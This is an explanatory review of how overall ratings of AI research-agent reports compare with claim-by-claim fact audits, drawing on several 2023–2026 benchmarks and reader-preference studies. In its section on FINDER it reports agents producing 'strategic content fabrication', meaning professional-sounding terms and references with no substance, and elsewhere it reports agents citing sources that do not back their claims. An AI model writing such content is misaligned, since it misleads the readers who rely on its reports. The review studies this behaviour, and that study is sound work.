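# When overall ratings of AI-written reports disagree with claim-by-claim audits

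## How reports are rated as a whole and checked claim by claim

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), an overview of such tools, describes how they increasingly follow the same loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, collected 100 reports from each of four commercial systems. Average length ranged from about 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for Perplexity to about 9,200 for Google's Gemini. Reports from Qwen, Alibaba's system, paired a claim with a cited source 117 times on average.

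A reader, or a language model standing in for one, can judge an AI-written report as a whole and give it an overall rating. A claim audit instead checks the report's statements one at a time against evidence. The two often disagree. A report can be rated highly despite many false or unsupported statements, and readers can find a report thin even when all its claims pass the audit. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) sets the standard that a report should be grounded in its sources, consistent across them and complete. An audit mostly tests grounding, while completeness is easier to judge from the whole report.

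Overall ratings are so common partly because checking each claim takes money and effort. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, put the cost of human checking at $4 for one machine-written biography of 110 to 155 words. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that a careful reader of a research report spends the most effort tracing each sentence to the passage that supports it.

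### Rating the whole report

The simplest overall rating is a single number. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) studied four search engines that answer in prose with citations, forerunners of today's research agents. People rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that a response was "a helpful and informative answer to the query". Fan and colleagues have a language model score each report's overall quality from 0 to 4. Both studies check sources in a separate step.

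In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two reports on the same question and picks the better one. This is easier than scoring because the rater doesn't have to decide what a score of 3 means, but one report wins even when both are bad. Preferences also vary a good deal between raters. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts score four reports on each of 50 questions, and found that the experts favoured the same report of a pair 68.44% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

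A rubric score builds the grade from separate criteria and so lies between an overall rating and an audit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, use four general dimensions (coverage, insight, instruction-following and clarity) and let a language model add one to three more to suit the task. The model gives every dimension a weight and splits it into weighted criteria. A judge model, meaning a language model that does the grading, then marks each criterion from 1 to 10, and the marks combine as follows:

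*rubric score = sum over dimensions of (dimension weight × weighted average of the marks within that dimension)*

The weights add up to 1, so the result stays on the ten-point scale. Du and colleagues also have their judge model mark a reference report alongside the one being tested, because a judge model that marks one report at a time tends to give everything a high mark. The final score is the tested report's mark divided by the sum of the two marks, so a report rated as good as the reference scores 50%.

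These rubrics deliberately include little about factual accuracy. Wang and colleagues instruct the model that writes the extra dimensions to leave out factuality, because a separate check handles it. Du and colleagues strip the citation formatting before grading, because long citations disrupt the judge model.

A rubric score is also not a substitute for an overall rating. Fan and colleagues report scores for four systems on comprehensiveness, coherence, clarity and insightfulness. Gemini ranks second when these four scores are averaged, at 3.38, but last on the separate score for overall quality, at 2.93. The same judge model graded the same reports both times, so its overall rating reflected something the four criteria missed.

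### Checking the claims one at a time

An audit starts by splitting the text into units to check. Sentences are awkward units because they contain several claims each. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 claims per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones. They therefore split the text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. Liu and colleagues used whole sentences, arguing that linguistics offers no clear definition of a claim.

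Claims can lose their context when a report is cut into pieces. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give the example "He was 25 years old", which nobody can check until the missing details are restored, as in "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The auditor has to restore these details, and also drops sentences that state nothing about the world, such as an offer of further help.

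The auditor then needs evidence to check each statement against. Du and colleagues fetch the web page each statement cites, so they don't count statements without a citation. Min and colleagues checked everything against English Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues use an agent to search the web for each statement, cited or not. Auditors can't always retrieve the evidence. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) could not retrieve about 15% of the cited addresses because of paywalls and dead links, and they excluded those sources from the calculations that needed their text.

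The auditor then labels each claim. Rashkin and colleagues count a claim as supported if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to this passage, …" with the claim filled in. Liu and colleagues rate each citation as giving full, partial or no support. *DeepResearchEval* labels claims "right", "wrong" or "unknown", which correspond to supported, wrong and unverifiable. The distinction between wrong and unverifiable matters because unverifiable claims outnumbered wrong ones for every system in that study.

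What remains is counting.

- Supported share = supported claims ÷ all claims checked.
- Citation precision = citations that back the statement they are attached to ÷ all citations.
- Citation recall = statements fully backed by their citations ÷ all statements that need backing.

Measuring both precision and recall helps catch reports that do well on only one of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a response citing every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. Recall would be almost zero for a report with one sound citation and fifty uncited assertions, even though its precision would be perfect. Liu and colleagues also count a citation that supports only part of a statement towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

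An invented passage about an invented town shows the whole procedure:

> Tolverton opened its tram line in 2011 (source A). The line is 14 kilometres long and carries 30,000 passengers a day (source B). Road deaths in the town fell by a third between 2010 and 2020 (source C). No other town of its size has built a tram since.

| Claim | Content of the cited source | Does the citation back it? | Result of a wider search | Label on all the evidence |
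|---|---|---|---|---|
| The line opened in 2011 | A, a leaflet from 2010, gives 2011 as the opening year | Yes | Council records show a delay and an opening in 2012 | Wrong |
| The line is 14 km long | B gives 14 km | Yes | Maps agree | Supported |
| It carries 30,000 passengers a day | B gives 13,000 | No | The operator's figures match B | Wrong |
| Road deaths fell by a third, 2010 to 2020 | C lists 12 deaths in 2010 and 8 in 2020 | Yes | Police figures agree | Supported |
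| No other town of its size has built a tram since | No citation | No | Nothing that settles it | Unverifiable |

The passage cites Source B for two claims, so it has four pairs of claim and citation. The source supports the claim in three of them, so citation precision is 75%. Three of the five claims are fully supported by their citations, which makes citation recall 60%. When the claims are checked against all the evidence, only two are supported, so the supported share is 40%.

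The scores also depend on the unit being counted. If the auditor counts whole sentences, as Liu and colleagues do, recall falls to two in four and precision to two in three, because B supports only half of its sentence. Readers can't tell much from a published audit figure until they know what the auditors counted, and against what.

### Support is one thing and truth another

The opening date in the Tolverton passage is false, but it matches the cited page, so an audit that checks only that page passes it.

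Rashkin and colleagues openly accept that their test does not judge whether a statement is true, and they leave the quality of the source to a separate check. Liu and colleagues also write that "verifiability is not factuality", but defend verifiability because it lets readers open the source and decide whether to trust it. Wang and colleagues consider it a defect that citation checks don't test truth, so their agent searches for its own evidence.

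A wider search gets closer to the truth, but the audit then relies on the auditor's sources instead of the report's. Min and colleagues define support relative to a source that readers consider reliable. They examined 30 claims that annotators had marked as unsupported by Wikipedia, and found that one of these labels was due to a Wikipedia page that was inconsistent and wrong, and three were due to annotator mistakes. From here on, "supported" therefore means supported by the evidence that the particular audit used.

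The presence of a citation is a poor guide to whether a sentence is supported. In the biographies that Min and colleagues took from Perplexity's early search engine, 36.0% of supported sentences and 37.6% of unsupported ones had a citation. Venkit and colleagues handle this by filling in two grids for each answer, one for which sources each statement cites and one for which sources support it. Comparing the grids reveals citations to sources that don't support the statement. It also reveals statements that cite something else when a good source for them is in the reference list.

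### Three ways for the grades to disagree

Wang and colleagues used both a rubric and an audit to grade 100 reports from each of nine systems. Their results show two of the three kinds of disagreement.

A disagreement of level occurs when reports get a high rating despite many bad claims, or a low rating despite few. Gemini had the best rubric score of the nine, 8.51 out of 10. Its average report contained 87 checkable statements, of which about 4 were wrong and 16 unverifiable, so nearly a quarter failed. A score out of ten can't be converted into a share of supported claims, so whether these results contradict each other depends on what one takes 8.51 to mean. Disagreements of level deserve the most caution because the score also depends on the judge. When GPT-5 replaced Gemini's own model as judge, the same reports scored 5.29, though they still came first.

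Comparing how the two methods rank systems doesn't require converting one score into the other. Manus, a general-purpose agent, ranked eighth of nine on the rubric but first on the share of claims that were supported, at 82.3%. Claude ranked second on the rubric and eighth on the share of supported claims.

In the third kind of disagreement, readers prefer the report with the weaker claims when comparing two reports. Averages can hide this completely. *DeepResearch Bench* shows that scores can reliably identify the better system and still be a weak guide to a single report, although it compares a judge model's rubric scores with human experts' ratings. The correlation between the two was 0.995 across the average scores of four systems. Within single tasks it averaged about 0.60, even after Du and colleagues dropped 13 of the 50 tasks because the experts' own ratings were too inconsistent.

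Studies of system order usually summarise it with a rank correlation. This number looks only at places in the two league tables and ignores the gaps between scores. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when knowing a system's place in one table tells nothing about its place in the other. In the common version, named after Charles Spearman, one takes the difference between each system's two places, squares it and adds up the squares. With *n* systems and no ties:

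*rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))*

For the nine systems in Wang and colleagues' study, the squared rank differences add up to 130, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 780/720, or about −0.08. This is close to no correlation, even though six of the systems (Gemini, OpenAI, Qwen, Doubao, Grok and Perplexity) are in the same relative order on both grades. The figure is low because of the other three, Claude, Manus and DeepSeek. With so few systems, a rank correlation is best read alongside the rankings.

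### How noise lowers a correlation

A low correlation between two grades is weak evidence that they measure different things, because chance affects both. An expert's mark depends partly on which expert gives it, and an audit's result depends partly on which pages that run finds. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between reports. The correlation between two independent gradings of the same reports gives an estimate of it.

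Suppose that each score is a true value plus a random error, and that the errors in the rating have no connection with those in the audit. The errors widen the spread of both scores without making them move together any more than before. A correlation divides the joint movement by the spread, so it shrinks, and by a known amount:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the audit)*

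If the rating has a reliability of 0.5 and the audit has a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 1 between them would show up as only about 0.55, the square root of their product (0.30). A true correlation of 0.8 would show up as 0.44, which many readers would take for a weak relationship.

These reliabilities are invented, but published agreement figures give no reason to assume that real ones are much higher for single reports. The experts in *DeepResearch Bench* disagreed on nearly a third of pairs. For audits, Venkit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between a judge model's labels and human labels over 100 checks of whether claims were supported. The share of claims supported in a report should be steadier than a single label, because it averages over dozens of them.

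Averaging reduces the effect of chance. If three independent raters each have a reliability of 0.5, their average has a reliability of 0.75, which raises the ceiling on the correlation in the example from 0.55 to 0.67. Averaging over 100 reports per system removes far more of the chance variation, which is one reason correlations across systems tend to be higher than correlations across reports.

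Noise pulls a correlation towards zero, but it does not make a positive correlation negative, except by chance when there are few systems. The formula fails if the two grades share errors, as they may when one judge model produces both. The observed correlation can then be too high. Wang and colleagues ran their rubric three times with the same judge model and got the same order each time, with scores that barely changed, but this does not rule out errors because a judge model can repeat its own mistakes.

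## Benchmarks that score the same systems both ways

Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 score each research agent's report-writing with a rubric and also audit its evidence. The rubric and audit rankings are unrelated or slightly opposed in two of the benchmarks and match only loosely in the other two. All four publish averages per system, which can't show which of two reports on the same question is better supported. The rank correlations below were calculated for this report from the published tables.

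### The same systems in two orders

Wang and colleagues gave nine systems 100 tasks that a language model had written for 50 invented users. One task is to compare the nutritional quality of plant-based meat in the US and the EU. Seven experts with doctorates reviewed the 155 candidate tasks, and 80% of them had the approval of at least four experts. Most of the reports date from August and September 2025.

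| System | Rubric score (out of 10) | Supported share | Claims checked per report | Wrong | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.51 | 76.6% | 87.0 | 4.2 | 16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.53 | 60.7% | 57.3 | 6.2 | 16.4 |
| OpenAI | 7.28 | 76.2% | 46.0 | 2.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 | 7.17 | 72.4% | 37.5 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Doubao | 7.06 | 69.5% | 80.8 | 7.4 | 17.2 |
| Grok 4 | 6.92 | 61.8% | 47.2 | 5.4 | 12.6 |
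| Perplexity | 6.86 | 58.9% | 61.3 | 9.1 | 16.1 |
| Manus | 5.95 | 82.3% | 57.9 | 2.2 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek | 5.25 | 76.4% | 25.1 | 1.8 | 4.1 |

Excluding Manus and DeepSeek raises the rank correlation from −0.08 to about 0.64. Excluding systems after seeing their scores proves nothing, but it shows that the disagreement comes mostly from these two.

Manus and DeepSeek lose marks for different reasons. DeepSeek's reports average 5,500 characters, about a ninth the length of Gemini's. The judge model scored them third best for clarity (8.4) but lowest for coverage and insight. They contain few errors but say little. Manus's reports are more than five times as long as DeepSeek's, so brevity can't explain its low score. It came last on clarity and second from last on coverage and insight. Claude, by contrast, got the second-highest mark for insight, but about two in five of its claims failed the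 audit.

In *MiroEval*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on reports from March 2026, with newer versions of most of these systems. The tasks are new, but the audit method comes from the earlier benchmark and several people worked on both, so this isn't an independent replication. Of the 100 tasks, 70 are text-only, and all 13 systems attempted those.

| System | Rubric score (out of 100) | Supported share | Claims checked per report | Wrong claims per report |
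|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 76.7 | 81.1% | 65 | 2.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75.7 | 65.4% | 79 | 8.5 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 74.3 | 79.4% | 60 | 2.6 |
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini | 74.0 | 76.2% | 64 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI | 73.8 | 83.3% | 57 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2 | 71.3% | 80 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.3 | 69.8% | 58 | 4.8 |
| Doubao | 64.2 | 64.9% | 87 | 11.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 63.3 | 71.8% | 75 | 6.9 |
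| ChatGLM | 63.2 | 68.6% | 81 | 8.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 60.0 | 73.1% | 33 | 3.5 |
| Grok | 58.7 | 63.7% | 43 | 5.3 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 55.4 | 72.6% | 37 | 2.7 |

Here the rank correlation across all 13 systems is about 0.42, but it falls to about 0.01 without the three MiroThinker systems. Those three come from MiroMind, the company behind the benchmark, and half of the text-only tasks follow patterns from MiroMind's own product testing. They are also variants of one design, so they hardly count as three separate pieces of evidence.

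Moonshot AI's Kimi is the clearest case of a well-rated system with weak support. Its insight score (79.8) is almost the highest of the 13 systems, yet a third of its claims fail. Manus has the lowest rubric score, and its supported share is now sixth instead of first. OpenAI's agent does well on both measures, so a system doesn't have to give up one for the other.

Splitting the 70 text-only tasks by source helps check whether a few odd questions produced this pattern. Half come from the product-testing patterns and half from an automatic generator that follows web trends. The rank correlation is about 0.45 on the first half and 0.37 on the second. Kimi ranks second on the rubric in both halves, but eleventh on supported share in the first and twelfth in the second.

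### Tasks on which the two scores agree

The other 30 tasks in *MiroEval* come with attachments such as images, PDFs and spreadsheets. Ten of the systems can handle them, and on these tasks the two rankings are nearly the same, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. Any explanation of why the scores disagree has to be consistent with this result.

One possible reason is that the rubric for these tasks overlaps with the audit. Ye and colleagues extract key facts from the attachment and add criteria for whether the report respects them. In one task, the attachment was an image of a ranking of software vendors that contained only names and positions. ChatGLM's report gave growth rates as if they came from the image, and the judge model gave it 0.5 out of 10 on that criterion. In the two tasks with published weights, these criteria make up a fifth of the rubric score. But the overlap can't be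 the main cause, because the marks for coverage alone have a rank correlation of about 0.90 with supported share.

The choice of systems explains more of the difference. Kimi and Doubao are excluded because they don't take attachments, and Kimi had the largest mismatch in the text-only results. The other ten systems have a correlation of about 0.58 on the text-only tasks, well above the 0.42 with Kimi and Doubao included. The rest of the difference comes mostly from Qwen and Manus. On the tasks with attachments, their shares of supported claims fall to the bottom of the table, where their rubric scores already were.

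That last change may be partly due to chance. Six of the ten systems have supported shares between 69.9% and 71.6% on the attachment tasks, so repeating the audit could easily reorder them. But even if those six were ranked in the reverse order of their rubric scores, the correlation would still be about 0.58, because the same four systems lead both tables. The agreement on these tasks is probably real, but less exact than 0.92 suggests.

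### Two earlier benchmarks that check citations

The 2025 benchmarks use citation precision as their audit, which leaves out uncited claims. Du and colleagues scored four research agents and 12 chat models with web search, using a rubric in which 50 means as good as the reference report. Among the four agents, the two with the highest rubric scores have the lowest citation precision. The rank correlation between the two measures is −0.60 for the agents, but four systems are far too few to draw much from it. Across all 16 systems, it is about −0.29.

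*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces FINDER, a benchmark that rewrites the same 100 tasks to be longer and stricter and keeps both scoring methods. Three agents appear in both benchmarks.

| Agent | Rubric score, *DeepResearch Bench* | Citation precision, *DeepResearch Bench* | Rubric score, FINDER | Citation precision, FINDER |
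|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.88 | 81.44% | 50.95 | 57.09% |
| OpenAI | 46.98 | 77.96% | 46.25 | 65.98% |
| Perplexity | 42.25 | 90.24% | 41.62 | 5.25% |

Rubric scores barely change from the earlier benchmark, but citation precision falls for all three systems. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to the harder prompts. That may be right for Gemini and OpenAI, but Perplexity's precision of 5.25% looks suspect. Its reports still contained an average of 29 correctly supported citations, compared with 31 in the earlier benchmark. If precision were 5.25% in every report, the reports would need to average about 560 cited statements each to reach that number. Precision could vary between reports, which would change this estimate, but an error in extracting the citations seems more likely than a sharp decline in the agent's performance.

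Ten of FINDER's 13 entries have both a rubric score and a citation score, and the rank correlation between the two is about 0.32, or 0.45 without Perplexity. One system appears twice among the ten, once with English prompts and once with Chinese. The three entries with no citation score include Kimi K2, which came second on the rubric.

FINDER also gives some idea of how much agreement to expect between any two scores. Experts wrote checklists for its tasks, with 419 items in all, covering things such as a report's structure and depth of analysis. Across all 13 entries, the rank correlation between rubric score and checklist pass rate is also about 0.32. Tongyi, an open model, has the lowest rubric score but the second-best pass rate. Two ways of grading a report's quality can therefore disagree as much as a quality grade and a citation check do. This makes a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 between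 a rubric score and a citation check weak evidence that the rubric misses facts in particular.

Zhang and colleagues also classified the failures in about 1,000 reports, using five language models and a panel of human experts to build the categories. The most common category, at 19% of failures, was "strategic content fabrication", meaning professional-sounding terms, methods or references that have no substance. Such text could score well for depth with a judge model that doesn't look anything up and then fail a claim-by-claim audit, though the study did not test this.

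### The number of claims and the share supported

A system can increase its share of supported claims by making fewer, safer claims. Both 2026 benchmarks raise the possibility of a trade-off between how much a report states and how much of it is supported.

Adding claims to a report lowers its share of supported claims whenever the new claims are supported less often than the existing ones. Over the 70 text-only tasks in *MiroEval*, the auditor checked 1,552 more claims from Kimi than from OpenAI, of which 367 were supported, 425 were wrong and 760 were unverifiable. It's as if Kimi had added claims to OpenAI's reports and only 24% of them were supported. A reader who wants as many leads as possible might still accept that tradeoff, but someone who has to check each claim before using it probably wouldn't.

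There is only weak evidence of a general trade-off between the number of claims checked and the share supported. The rank correlation between the two is about −0.37 in *MiroEval* but only −0.05 in *DeepResearchEval*, even though Wang and colleagues suggest a trade-off there. Longer reports tend to have lower supported shares in *MiroEval* (−0.40) but higher ones in *DeepResearchEval* (0.40). Gemini made the most claims in *DeepResearchEval* and still had the second-highest supported share.

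Comparisons between models from the same company also show that more material lowers accuracy in some systems but not in others. In the results of Du and colleagues, Perplexity's Sonar Pro scored 38.93 on the rubric, with a citation precision of 79%. Sonar Reasoning Pro, the version with added reasoning, scored slightly higher, at 40.22, but its precision was about half as high, at 39%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 12 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had more than three times as many backed citations, yet both had a precision of about 94%.

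The rubric score is more consistently related to the *number* of supported claims than to their share.

| Benchmark | Systems | Rubric score and supported share | Rubric score and number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepResearch Bench* (citations) | 16 | −0.29 | 0.64 |
| FINDER (citations) | 10 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| *DeepResearchEval* | 9 | −0.08 | 0.33 |
| *MiroEval*, text only | 13 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
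| *MiroEval*, with attachments | 10 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Every value in the right-hand column is positive. This makes sense because all these rubrics reward coverage, and a report with more sound material covers more. The bad claims that come with it don't lower the score on a rubric that doesn't check facts. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from dividing by the number of claims. DeepSeek's short reports, for example, have a high percentage of sound claims but a low number of them. The counts need some caution because Wang and colleagues tell their auditor to concentrate on a report's core claims and not to check every sentence.

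### Few systems, noisy grades and unverifiable claims

With only nine systems, the rank correlation of −0.08 is very uncertain, with a rough 95% range of −0.7 to 0.6. For the 13 systems with a correlation of 0.42, the range is −0.2 to 0.8. Both ranges treat the systems as a random sample, which they aren't. The benchmarks therefore can't rule out a moderate positive relationship between the two scores, but they make it unlikely that the scores are interchangeable.

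Random variation in grading is a less convincing explanation for the low figures. Ye and colleagues graded the attachment reports of four systems three times. Gemini's supported share varied the most, from 73.7% to 70.0% to 72.7%. This variation is much smaller than the differences between systems on the text-only tasks, where the share ranged from 63.7% to 83.3%. By a rough calculation from these figures, the system averages have a reliability of about 0.95. If the rubric scores are equally reliable, a true correlation of 1 would still be measured as about 0.95. The repeated grading used the same reports, so it doesn't capture the variation from running an agent again, but averaging over 70 tasks should keep that variation small.

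Changing the judge model affects the level of the scores much more than their order. Ye and colleagues regraded six systems with Google's models in place of OpenAI's. Rubric scores rose by 15 to 19 points and supported shares by 6 to 12, but the systems' order on each measure stayed the same. The six did not include Kimi or Manus, the two systems with the largest mismatches. In *DeepResearchEval*, which did include Manus and Claude, rubric scores from GPT-5 have a rank correlation of −0.10 with supported share, almost the same as before.

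Most failed claims in both 2026 benchmarks (61% to 81%, depending on the system) are unverifiable rather than wrong. An unverifiable claim may well be true, for instance when the evidence is behind a paywall, so a low supported share could exaggerate how bad a report is. However, counting only wrong claims as failures hardly changes the result. The rank correlation becomes 0.08 in *DeepResearchEval* and 0.48 on the text-only tasks of *MiroEval*, or 0.09 without MiroMind's own systems.

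A bigger limit on these results is that the rubric in *DeepResearchEval* deliberately ignores factual accuracy. This keeps the two scores separate, which is useful in a comparison, but it also means that missed errors aren't a failure of the rubric. Still, it is surprising that more capable systems aren't clearly better on both scores. One would expect a stronger model with better search to write better reports and get more of its facts right, which alone should produce a positive correlation.

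Experts might not rate these reports as the judge model does. The best evidence that they would comes from Du and colleagues, whose judge model agreed with experts on 71% of pairs of reports, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. With a plain request for a score instead of their rubric, agreement was only 59%. This evidence is limited, though, because the experts were scoring much the same qualities as the rubric covers.

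Ye and colleagues asked five volunteers to rank ten systems on five tasks, showing them each report and the record of the research behind it. The volunteers' ranking had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the benchmark's combined score, which averages the rubric score, the share of supported claims and a grade for the research process. Among the separate text-only scores, their ranking correlated more closely with the rubric score (0.95) than with the share of supported claims (0.71). Five tasks provide only weak evidence, and votes from many readers are a better test.

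### How far to trust the fact-checker

Both 2026 benchmarks used GPT-5-mini for fact-checking. Wang and colleagues had four experts label 80 statements, counting both wrong and unverifiable ones as failures. The experts and the fact-checker agreed on 73% of the statements.

Another expert, assisted by GPT-5.2, then re-examined 20 of the disputed statements and sided with the fact-checker on 70% of them. In one, a report claimed that DeepSeek had used "2,788M" hours of computing time to train a model. The true figure is 2.788 million, a thousand times smaller, and the first experts had missed the error. If the fact-checker was also right wherever it had agreed with the first experts, its overall accuracy was about 90%. That estimate is probably too high, because nobody re-examined the statements on which the fact-checker and the first experts agreed, and GPT-5.2 is from the same family of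 models as the fact-checker.

The fact-checker's mistakes may not affect all systems equally. In all five disputed cases printed in the paper, the first experts accepted the claim and the fact-checker didn't. Two of those rejections were errors. In one, the fact-checker found a source with exactly the price range in the claim but still called the claim unverifiable. In the other, it rejected a broad claim that AI triage tools identify people with life-threatening conditions, because no single source backed the claim for every tool. If such strictness is typical, the published shares are too low for every system. They could be most understated for systems that interpret a lot, such as Claude and Kimi, because broad claims are harder to pin to a source, but a sample of 80 is too small to tell.

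The fact-checker also makes errors in the other direction. Ye and colleagues describe a report that put the growth of a revenue line at "over 200%" when the company had reported nearly 400%. The fact-checker passed the claim because 400 is more than 200, but the human annotator marked it wrong.

A separate grade in *MiroEval* gives some reason to trust the audit's ordering. A judge model grades how well each report's main conclusions trace back to the record of the system's searches and notes, without checking claims on the web. Across the 13 systems, this grade has a rank correlation of about 0.77 with supported share and 0.53 with the rubric score. Excluding MiroMind's three systems lowers the correlations to 0.54 and 0.15, but the gap remains. Kimi ranks tenth on this grade, close to its rank on supported share and far from its second place on the rubric.

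## Readers' votes compared with citation checks

The five volunteers in *MiroEval* ranked systems much as the rubric did. Larger studies of readers' preferences mostly cover shorter answers with citations, and their results conflict. When members of the public voted, they gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as sound ones, but researchers who voted on answers about scientific papers marked irrelevant citations down.

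### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023 and hired 34 crowdworkers to rate how helpful each answer was and then check its citations. Helpfulness, which the study calls perceived utility, averaged 4.50 out of 5. But citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

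| Search engine | Perceived utility (1 to 5) | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |

The correlation between utility and precision across the four systems is −0.96. YouChat got the highest rating even though almost nine in ten of its sentences lacked full support.

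A correlation across only four systems is weak evidence, however large it is. If two scores are unrelated and each follows a bell curve, four pairs are equally likely to give any correlation between −1 and 1, so a value as extreme as 0.96 in either direction would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The rough 95% range around −0.96 runs from −1 to about 0. Removing YouChat alone changes the correlation between utility and recall from −0.53 to +0.96. The ratings are also bunched near the top of the scale, with only 0.28 points between the best and the worst.

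Averages for four systems also can't show how helpfulness and citation accuracy are related in single answers. Liu and colleagues write that the responses that seem more helpful are often the ones with inaccurate citations, but in their results by type of question, utility and citation precision rise together. Google queries with a short answer in Wikipedia had an average utility of 4.62 and a citation precision of 77.4%, compared with 4.55 and 74.8% for queries with only a longer answer there, and 4.52 and 73.5% for queries with neither. Easier questions seem to raise both scores, even if the systems that cite most accurately seem less helpful.

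Liu and colleagues think copying explains the negative correlation. They had workers paste in the source sentences that supported each statement, and measured how many word sequences the statement and those sentences shared. On this measure, which runs from 0 to 100, Bing Chat scored 44.1 and the other systems scored between 22.3 and 30.0. A copied sentence almost always matches its source, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution and cited them correctly.

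This explanation is convincing for Bing Chat, but it explains the top of the table less well. YouChat copied somewhat more than Perplexity (28.6 against 22.3) and cited less accurately, but was still rated more helpful.

### Isolating one feature in thousands of votes

Later studies use thousands of pairwise votes, which makes it possible to compare answers and not just systems. The usual method is a regression called the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every system a strength, and analysts can add a term for any feature on which two answers differ, such as the number of citations:

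*log-odds that answer A wins = strength of A's system − strength of B's system + coefficient × (A's citations − B's citations)*

The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and the log-odds are their logarithm. Software then finds the strengths and coefficient that best fit the votes.

Suppose one system beats another in 60% of their comparisons overall, but in 65% when it cites more than its rival and 55% when it cites less. The system's overall strength is the same in both cases and can't explain the gap, so in the model, the gap counts as an effect of citations. Analysts normally rescale the differences to compare features with different units. A coefficient of 0.29 then means that an answer one rescaled unit ahead of an otherwise equal rival wins about 57% of votes instead of 50%.

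The regression can only separate the effects of features that analysts include. If thorough answers tend to have more citations and nobody measures thoroughness, the citation coefficient will partly reflect readers' preference for thoroughness. The coefficients therefore show which features tend to accompany a win, but those features may not have caused it.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to votes from a public website of the same name. Visitors ask their own question, see answers from two anonymous models side by side and can vote whenever they like. The site collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks of spring 2025. Users tended to prefer longer answers (a coefficient of 0.33) and answers with more citations (0.21).

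To test whether citations had to support the claims to win votes, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare each claim in about 800 of the conversations with the page it cited. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and the number of irrelevant ones 0.27, so an answer one unit ahead on either count wins about 57% of votes. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. They conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations and may be swayed by the mere presence of a reference.

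That is the simplest reading, but errors in the labels could produce a similar result. If the language model labels many sound citations irrelevant, users' preference for sound citations will affect both coefficients and bring them closer together. The fact-checker in *DeepResearchEval* sometimes made this kind of mistake. Votes are also noisy. When three experts judged 100 of the pairs, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties.

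### Researchers' votes on scientific answers

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar platform for questions about scientific literature and has collected 20,832 votes. It started with 102 researchers, who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training for the task. The coefficients differ from those on the public site in almost every respect.

| Feature | Search Arena (public) | SciArena (researchers) |
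|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Number of citations | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.15, counted together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | See above |

Researchers favoured answers whose citations supported the text and penalised those whose citations didn't, while the number of citations hardly mattered. But the effects are small. An answer one unit ahead on supporting citations wins about 54% of votes against an otherwise equal answer, and about 58% if it also has one unit fewer of the citations that don't support the text. Many answers with worse citations therefore still win, even when the voters are researchers. The bottom rows aren't strictly comparable because Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, so some of the penalty could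 come from the contradictions.

In August 2026, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which depends on how evenly the citations are spread over different sources:

*diversity = −(sum over sources of share × log₂ share)*

Here a source's share is the fraction of the answer's citations that refer to it. An answer with eight citations has a diversity of 2 if it cites four sources twice each, and about 1.55 if it cites one source five times and three others once each.

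An answer's chance of winning rose by 1.8 percentage points (95% range 0.1 to 3.5) when its lead in diversity grew by one standard deviation, and fell by 3.5 points (−5.3 to −1.8) when its lead in the number of citations grew by one standard deviation. The diversity effect is less certain because its range barely excludes zero.

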